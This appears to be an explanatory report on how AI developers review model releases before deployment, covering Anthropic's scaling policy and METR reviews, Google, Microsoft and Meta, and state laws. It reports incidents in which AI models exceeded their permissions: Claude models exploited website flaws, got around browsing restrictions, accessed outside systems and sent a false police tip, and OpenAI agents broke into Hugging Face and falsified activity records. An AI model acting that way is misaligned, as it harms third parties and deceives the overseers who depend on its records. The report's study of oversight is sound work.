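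Anthropic can release a new model without a new Risk Report, but if it considers the model significantly more capable than any it has analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis at release. For a model that only staff use, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the risks are significantly greater, so staff may use the model for weeks before outsiders learn of those risks. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether such decisions still seem reasonable. This process is closer to the yearly approvals under Section 702 than to a ruling on a single warrant, because one review covers a range of activity and the company decides which releases need a closer look.

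After approving a Risk Report, the two officials send it to the board and the Trust with the internal comments. The board and the Trust must also approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the same danger anyway. An extra check makes sense there, since that argument will appeal most to a company under competitive pressure. The directors could presumably step in at other times through their ordinary authority over the chief executive, but the policy does not require them to vote. OpenAI's board committee has a clearer power to halt a release.

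Anthropic's employees provide another check. At least 200 of them see the full Risk Report, and any of them can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside firm examines whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Like the audit of the FBI's Woods Files, this examination does not assess whether the decisions were right.

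### Commitments tightened and loosened

In the first version of the policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI.

In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay a very capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with similar models have strong protections that it has not yet matched.

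The table lists the main changes.

| Version | Tighter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full testing every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for help with state weapons programmes | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
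| 3.0 (February 2026) | Regular public Risk Reports and safety goals | No unconditional promise to pause |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers | |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Fewer staff sure to see the full Risk Report; narrower threshold for automated research |

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The people whose decisions the policy governs therefore draft its amendments. Anthropic's changelog includes reasons for most changes but not how directors voted or whether the Trust objected.

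Some changes to Anthropic's policy came soon after the company had broken a rule, or soon before it had to apply one. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had produced better tests, and extended the interval to six months. Version 2.2 of the policy, which narrowed a security standard, took effect in May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk it had in mind came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to that risk.

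The July 2026 change was to the threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross this threshold is for AI to double the rate of AI progress. Under the new wording, a model does not cross it this way if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The change took effect a week before 15 July, the date on which the next Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models. The report concluded that they had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress would not show. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to get this result, but Anthropic can revise the standard for its own models shortly before an assessment, while an FBI agent applying for a warrant cannot revise the definition of probable cause.

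Critics object most to the loss of the promise to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin raised this objection with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and listed safety decisions that he said had cost the company money, including a delay to its Mythos model.

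### Releases with conditions

Anthropic does not have to publish how many releases its officials consider, delay or refuse. The documented cases in which safety concerns changed an outcome resemble modified warrants, since the model or the testing went ahead with conditions:

- In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger "ASL-3" protections, because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to need them. They include filters against requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and better security against theft of the model.
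- In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that this was becoming hard to establish with confidence. As it had promised when it launched the previous model, it published a separate report on the risk that the new one might sabotage people's work.
- It offers its most capable model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is on general release with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos.
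- In October 2026 it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after models had acted on real websites.

The Mythos restriction is the most substantial of these, because it withholds a finished product from paying customers. It also resembles a surveillance order that a judge has narrowed.

The comparison is limited because nobody outside Anthropic knows what it originally planned to release. The US courts can count modifications because they know what the government first asked for, but we cannot tell which of Anthropic's release conditions came from the review and which the product teams had already chosen.

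### METR's October 2026 review

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report on the models it had in use on 15 July. The most capable was Model 2, an unreleased system that was a modest improvement on Mythos 5. Staff used Model 2 heavily to write software and produce training data. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

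The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for that estimate in eight steps. The main ones fall into three groups:

- The models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly.
- Training has probably not given them seriously harmful aims that Anthropic has failed to notice.
- If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

The section also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which makes the model a reviewer of the case for its own safety.

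Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

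This agreement is only partly reassuring, because an argument from limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by the time the review appeared. If METR is right, the company needs better evidence about its safeguards and its models' aims before the capability argument no longer holds.

METR called its review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Examples in that version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could share this conclusion publicly but not the examples behind it.

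Anthropic wrote the report and selected the evidence in it, so it largely determined what METR could examine. METR was probably not paid, since it evaluated Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement.

The review could not block anything, because it appeared on 20 October, more than three months after the date it concerned, and the policy gives outside reviewers no vote on a release. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after receiving the company's comments and kept all their conclusions. Allowing such a critical review to appear is evidence of Anthropic's good faith, though readers might not learn of a review that it had vetoed.

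### Earlier reviews

METR's earlier reviews changed Anthropic's documents, but there is no public sign that they changed a release. The first, in October 2025, covered a trial report that Anthropic wrote as practice for future obligations. In that report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned models was very low but not fully negligible. Two other Anthropic employees reviewed the report internally. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and the exchange led both sides to revise their texts.

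In March, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other non-public material that Anthropic provided. Anthropic then gave METR a revised version, which METR reviewed separately. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic again prepared changes, and METR wrote an updated review. This process resembles the exchange over a draft surveillance application, except that Anthropic had already published its conclusions.

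METR also tests some models before release, but has little time to do so. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did too well for the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident judgment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

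METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. It relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

### More access and heavier redaction

Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks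 and access to internal tools. Jurkovic and colleagues had started work before the announcement and did not have this access.

The announcement answers the complaint that outsiders see too little, though it does not address METR's criticism of the Risk Report's methods.

METR published the first results on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which appears to be the one Anthropic reworded in July.

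This disagreement matters in practice because the policy requires a full outside review only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version could not judge Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met, so it can avoid the requirement by concluding that the threshold is still some way off, although the Trust can request a review at any time.

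The new access also came with limits on what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also listed, as far as it could, the important evidence it could not discuss.

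In October METR published everything it wrote. In November it saw far more evidence than it had in October, but could show readers little of what mattered most. The November arrangement probably produces better judgments, but the public has to take more of them on trust. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, which makes the redactions a greater loss because other experts cannot check METR's interpretation.

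### Whether METR is independent

In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Anthropic can end METR's access, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors.

Gyges also doubted METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Anthropic's rules for a full outside review are looser. They exclude reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic or a relative, partner or housemate who works there, but not reviewers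 with friends there.

METR has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic's arguments were inadequate, which is some evidence against the worry about bias. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic selects the reviewers for a full outside review, with the Trust's approval. METR is therefore partly independent at best. Only a law could change that, and several proposals for compulsory review would do so.

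### Incidents that Anthropic found late

Pre-release reviews depend on the company knowing what its models have done. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had acted on real websites when they should not have. The models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms, and got around restrictions on data or on their own browsing tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

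In July, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

More serious incidents took longer to find. On 30 July Anthropic had reported three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that this search missed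 some transcripts. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic could repeat and widen its search because it had kept the records, whereas the FBI's search filter had left none. Preparing for an outside review also led staff to transcripts that the company's own search had missed.

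The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found another case through its own testing, so it did not need Anthropic to report it. The institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

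Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, attributes the summer's incidents partly to poor operational security. It also identifies two faults in the models, which tended to reason their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company improved its containment and monitoring, and planned an independent review with METR.

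The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published its sabotage report on that model in February, and METR reviewed the report in March, months before anyone at the company found the incident. Knowing about it might have affected their conclusions, since Anthropic raised its risk estimate in August because of similar cases. Unlike the FBI staff, who knew the facts missing from the Carter Page applications, Anthropic's staff apparently did not know about the incident. But METR could not have told from the report that anything was missing, just as the judges in the Page case could not have told from the applications.

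## Release review at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta also review their own products before release, but outsiders know less about their reviews than about OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Google names a forum that approves models but says little about how it works. Microsoft counts the cases its reviewers receive. Meta reviews products for privacy because a US regulator requires it to, so its review is the industry's best example of compulsory self-review.

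### Who approves a Google model

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026). The report does not list the forum's members or specify whether an executive can overrule it. Other forums review applications built on the models. A separate body, the AGI Futures Council, includes senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It makes recommendations about the long-term risks and benefits of very advanced AI and doesn't appear to vote on individual releases.

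The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) does not mention the forum. It allows a model that has reached a danger threshold to go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk. The February 2025 version was more specific and named three councils that might approve the company's response to a dangerous model: the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

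*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, judged the new version of the framework an improvement overall, mainly because it tracks some risks earlier and asks for better security. But the review called the governance section thin. The section does not identify who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

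The framework is clearer about the steps before the decision. Google tests a new model for dangerous capabilities before its first external release. The results may show that the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, where it could contribute to severe harm, or a lower "tracked" level, where the harm would be significant but not severe. The framework treats a model below both levels as acceptable without further review. For a model at either level, staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. At the critical level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

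Three of Google's rules leave it a lot of room:

- A small release to trusted testers can go ahead without the full capability assessment, if the governance function accepts the risk.
- When Google assesses the risk of misuse, it may take into account that competitors already offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards. Unlike Anthropic's policy, Google's framework adds no extra approver for a case that depends heavily on this argument.
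- Internal use needs approval only if the model has reached a threshold for automating AI research or evading human control, and only for "high-risk" uses such as building security infrastructure.

The last rule goes further than a review required only for public releases. But it is written for employees using a model in their work, so it might not cover a capability test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

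### When Google publishes its evidence

In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's limits and safety results. Google had promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a card was "forthcoming", but Google still had not published one a week later.

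Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) ran to six pages and appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the documentation "meager" and found the delay worrying. Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments, and said a detailed technical report would follow once the model family was fully available. Google said it planned one such report per family. Bankston objected that this could leave out specialised versions, which can behave very differently from the original model.

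The dispute was about disclosure, and nobody showed that Google had skipped its internal review. But without a report, outsiders had only the company's word that the review had taken place. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul promise.

Google has since been faster to publish model cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives November 2025 as the date of both the card and the model. Google also published a report explaining why it considered Gemini 3 safe to deploy, and obtained assessments from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research.

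On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and give access only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). General access followed on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). This was a release with conditions, like Anthropic's restriction on Mythos, though Google's restriction lasted only 13 days.

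Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far more detailed than the card of April 2025. It has separate sections on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and on independent outside testing in the first three areas. It also reports that AI had not significantly accelerated Google's AI research from end to end. The report is dated October, so the first users probably received the model before outsiders could read the evidence. Like a published warrant application, it records what the reviewers were given but can't show how often they have said no.

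### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review

Microsoft's best-documented review looks at what people will do with an AI system more than at how capable the model is. Since 2019, employees have had to report a planned use to the company's Office of Responsible AI if it could:

- affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to a job or a loan
- cause physical or psychological injury
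- restrict or undermine human rights

Specialists in the office then advise the team and can impose requirements beyond Microsoft's ordinary rules. The hardest cases go to more senior reviewers.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of May 2024 counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. Nearly 70 percent of the 2023 cases involved generative AI. The report did not include the number of projects that reviewers changed or declined, so readers cannot calculate an approval rate. A submission may also be anything from a quick question to a major product.

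Microsoft has made a few outcomes public. It turned down a California police force that wanted real-time facial recognition in body cameras and patrol cars. It released a voice-imitation tool only to approved customers for approved purposes. These cases are evidence that the review can lead Microsoft to refuse a sale or restrict a product, but Microsoft chose which cases to publicize, and two out of 900 reveal little about the rest.

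Microsoft also has a safety framework for its most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it as the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI later gave its own compliance document the same title. Microsoft's framework makes named senior executives responsible for managing risk and commits the company to retesting models at least every six months.

### The Deployment Safety Board

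Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI and built products on its models, so a release by either company could create risks for both. In 2021 they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose approval either company needed before deploying a model above a certain level of capability. In principle this was a stronger check than an internal committee, because neither company controlled the board alone. But both stood to gain from a quick release, so neither was naturally inclined to oppose one.

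In the best-known test of the board, Microsoft did not wait for its approval. In late 2022 Microsoft tried a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that the trial had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. He said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out.

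Microsoft at first denied this and said the Indian trial had not used OpenAI's models. It then acknowledged that Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the trials beforehand, though it approved them later.

According to both accounts, users had the model before the reviewers had ruled. Microsoft described the trials as small, which is some defence, since a limited trial exposes fewer people. Even so, if a company can release a model first and seek approval later, its review works more like the emergency procedures in surveillance law, but without their fixed deadlines. In its first denial, Microsoft either did not know which model it had tested on the public or gave a wrong answer about it. The correction came only because a former insider had spoken to a reporter about 18 months after the event.

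### Meta's privacy review under a regulator's order

Meta, then called Facebook, agreed in 2019 to pay the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion to settle charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. A court approved the settlement in April 2020. Under the 20-year order, Meta must review every new or modified product, service or practice for privacy risks before launch and document its decisions.

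Meta's own staff carry out the reviews, so this is self-review. The order surrounds them with checks that no AI company's safety committee has:

- An outside assessor examines the privacy programme every two years. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.
- The assessor must gather and test evidence independently, and may not rely mainly on what Meta's managers say.
- The assessor reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors, whom only a supermajority of the board can dismiss.
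- Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify compliance, and a false certification can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

Under the second rule, the assessor depends less on the applicant for facts than the FISC or METR usually does. Meta's assessor can draw its own samples, though Meta pays for the work.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken the order, citing several gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had found in the privacy programme. The FTC proposed to bar Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied in full. This would have given an assessor who reviewed the programme retrospectively the power to block releases. Meta called the move a political stunt and went to court to challenge the FTC's power to change the settlement.

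The order does not prevent Meta from changing how it conducts the reviews. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Previously, a product could not launch until human assessors had approved it. The documents suggested that Meta was considering automation even for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

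Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated questions. This is a reasonable way to use scarce reviewers, since many changes to an app are trivial and Meta has reported reviewing more than a thousand products, features and data practices a month. The danger is that some products will be sorted wrongly, because the questionnaire relies entirely on the product team's answers, and a team that doesn't recognise a risk will describe its product as low-risk. A former Meta executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would create higher risks.

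Meta went ahead, and in October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for products, told staff that the company had moved from individual manual reviews to a more consistent, automated process and needed fewer people in some roles. He said the results had become more accurate and reliable. The assessor can check that claim, but the public can't because the FTC does not routinely publish the assessments in full.

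Meta makes release decisions for AI models under a separate, voluntary policy, its *Frontier AI Framework*. In it, Meta commits to stop developing a model if safeguards fail to control a catastrophic risk, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" the harm. The regulator's order requires an outside check on how a new photo feature uses personal data, but not on whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

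### How the companies' frameworks score

Frameworks like these are hard to compare because each company uses its own terms. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve of them against the same 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. For each criterion, a company scored between 0 percent (no mention) and 100 percent (an exemplary commitment). Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

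| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The totals are low partly because the criteria are demanding, having come from industries with decades of practice. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 percent overall and 75 percent on governance. The gap between current practice and competitors' existing commitments is widest in governance, where the median score is 20 percent.

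The governance criteria cover much of what matters for a release gate: who owns each risk, who decides whether to go ahead, who can challenge that decision, whether internal and external auditors check the process, and what the board oversees. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to proceed. Far fewer provided for anyone to question the decision. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50 percent. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive for these risks in any detail. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Consistent with that result, Anthropic had a veto over METR's October 2026 review, though it did not use it.

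A company can score highly without giving its reviewers power. OpenAI received 90 percent for its Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether a company describes a process, not how good it is. They also read only the frameworks, so a company could do better or worse in practice. For example, xAI promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

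Other choices affect the ranking. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind because its framework makes firmer commitments, but AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third. Since the scoring, Anthropic has rewritten its framework, in 2026, and Google has replaced its own. The study is most useful for showing the gaps that nearly every company shares, because these don't depend on a difference of a few points.

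### Review boards in other industries

Banks and hospitals began reviewing their algorithms before most AI developers had safety frameworks. Between July and September 2023, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, and eight of them had a review board at their organisation (*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2024).

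Five of the eight, all in health or finance, where regulators had long expected such controls, said their board could stop a project. The boards at the one technology company and the one government body could only advise. Interviewees saw enforcement as a particular problem where a board could not make the final decision. Of the 17 interviewees, 13 mentioned tension between responsible practice and profit.

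Nearly all interviewees found it hard to define success. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, but nobody could say what number would be good. One finance board measured success by the absence of public failures, which a careless board could also achieve for years through luck. Two interviewees wanted to track the mistakes that reviewers caught before deployment. That would be more informative, though a low number would be as ambiguous as a low count of refusals.

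The sample was small and the researchers chose it for variety, so it can't show how common such boards are. But it suggests that the difficulty of measuring a review board predates the debate about advanced AI and extends beyond it.

### Which companies publish counts

None of the six companies below is known to publish how many releases its reviewers refuse. Microsoft and Meta publish the closest figures, but these count uses and product changes, most of which don't involve releasing a new AI model. Google reports more than 350 exercises in 2025 by a team that attacks its products to find unexpected problems, but this figure counts tests rather than release decisions.

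| Company | Published count of reviews | Published count of refusals | Other evidence of refusals or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None known | None known | Court testimony about two formal requests for delay |
| Anthropic | None known | None known | Individual releases with conditions |
| Google DeepMind | None known | None known | Limited first release of Gemini 4 Argon |
| Microsoft | More than 900 Sensitive Uses submissions, 2019–2023 | None known | Selected examples, including a refused police contract |
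| Meta | More than 1,000 privacy reviews a month | None known | Gaps found by the outside assessor |
| xAI | None known | None known | None known |

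## Laws and proposals for outside review of AI releases

A company can release an advanced AI model in the United States or the European Union without prior approval from an outside body. The main laws require it to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and, in some cases, give an outside auditor or evaluator access. In June 2026, however, the US government used export controls, which were written to regulate trade, to force the removal of two Anthropic models from public access.

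The table runs roughly from the weakest reviewers to the strongest.

| Arrangement | What the outsider can do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Receive reports and seek fines | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, and write further rules | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Audit compliance once a year | Signed; audits begin in 2028 |
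| US and British government testing | Test a model early and give advice | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Demand evidence, impose fines, restrict or withdraw a model | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Licensed verifiers, resident examiners or a tribunal | Refuse a release, if the law gave them that power | Not in force |

### Published frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Stelling and colleagues note that the framework must also cover internal deployment. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company with these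 duties. It is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

The law requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who work on serious risks if they report dangers or violations to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The report says California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

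*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, also defends this approach. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write test procedures into a statute. But the FBI had detailed rules for checking its surveillance applications, and outsiders learned how often it broke them only when auditors examined the files.

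New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

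New York's more distinctive feature is a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The amendments give the department broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Financial regulators are used to examining companies' records, so the office could become a more active reviewer than the statute alone suggests, depending on the rules it writes and the staff it hires.

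### A yearly audit in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring an independent yearly audit of large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state with such a requirement. The audits begin in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require auditors to read documents on its premises or forbid them to take copies. The auditor reports any material departures from the law's requirements, including the requirement that the company follow its own framework. It also assesses whether the senior staff responsible have enough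 authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The usual worry about audits is that the company pays for them. Illinois bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses the auditor and can presumably replace it the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The auditor is therefore less independent than the FISC, or than Meta's privacy assessor, whom a regulator can remove.

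The audit also covers only the part of the law on frameworks and published reports, not the separate part on reporting incidents. It checks whether the company followed its procedures, as the FBI's Woods File audit did, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The Woods File auditors did not look for omitted facts, but this auditor can look for facts the company left out of its public reports.

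Illinois gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but defines such incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, but some falsified parts of their activity records. The fourth category might therefore cover a similar attack, though the company would be the first to decide whether it did.

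The law's definition of "deploy" covers only making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone does not require a published report. Large developers must instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

### Proposals for checking compliance

Companies could set up similar checks without waiting for a law. *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The team would assess whether the company's risk controls work and could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. Banks and other large companies have had such teams for decades. Most AI safety frameworks give internal auditors no role, as the SaferAI scores showed.

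Schuett acknowledges that senior management can capture an internal audit team and that audits slow a company down. He answers that internal audit is well established and is an obvious first step, even if it is not enough. The FBI's experience supports both the proposal and the worry about capture. Its Office of Internal Auditing measured how many searches met the standard, but the bureau left the office short of staff and then merged it into another division. To prevent this, a company's board could control the audit team's budget and the dismissal of its head.

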